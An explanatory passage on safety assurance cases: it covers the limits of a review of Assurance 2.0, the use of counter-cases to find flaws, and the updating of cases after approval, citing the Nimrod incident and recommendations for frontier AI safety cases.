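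The review was useful, but it did not test whether Assurance 2.0 works better than other methods. One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped to create the method. The reviewers had no comparison group and lacked internal documents, including any analysis of hazards. The two who tried to weigh the evidence mathematically found the exercise helpful but did not find its results directly useful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly urges developers of the most advanced AI to learn from established safety assurance.

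Before outsiders review the assurance case, its authors can look for flaws by writing a *counter-case*, which uses the best available evidence to argue that the system is unsafe. A colleague who had to argue that the ground-avoidance system would cause a crash would probably soon think of a false altitude reading. The exercise works best if finding a serious doubt counts as success, even when it delays the launch.

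A case also needs updating after approval. In November 2004, during work on the Nimrod safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave says this should have been a "wake up call". A new software release, a new use or a breached safety performance indicator should likewise reopen the part of the case it affects. The DeepMind reviewers add that AI developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the safety argument assumes the model lacks. They want each case to state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. If a system acts before anyone can intervene, someone also needs the authority to suspend it while the authors check whether the argument still holds.
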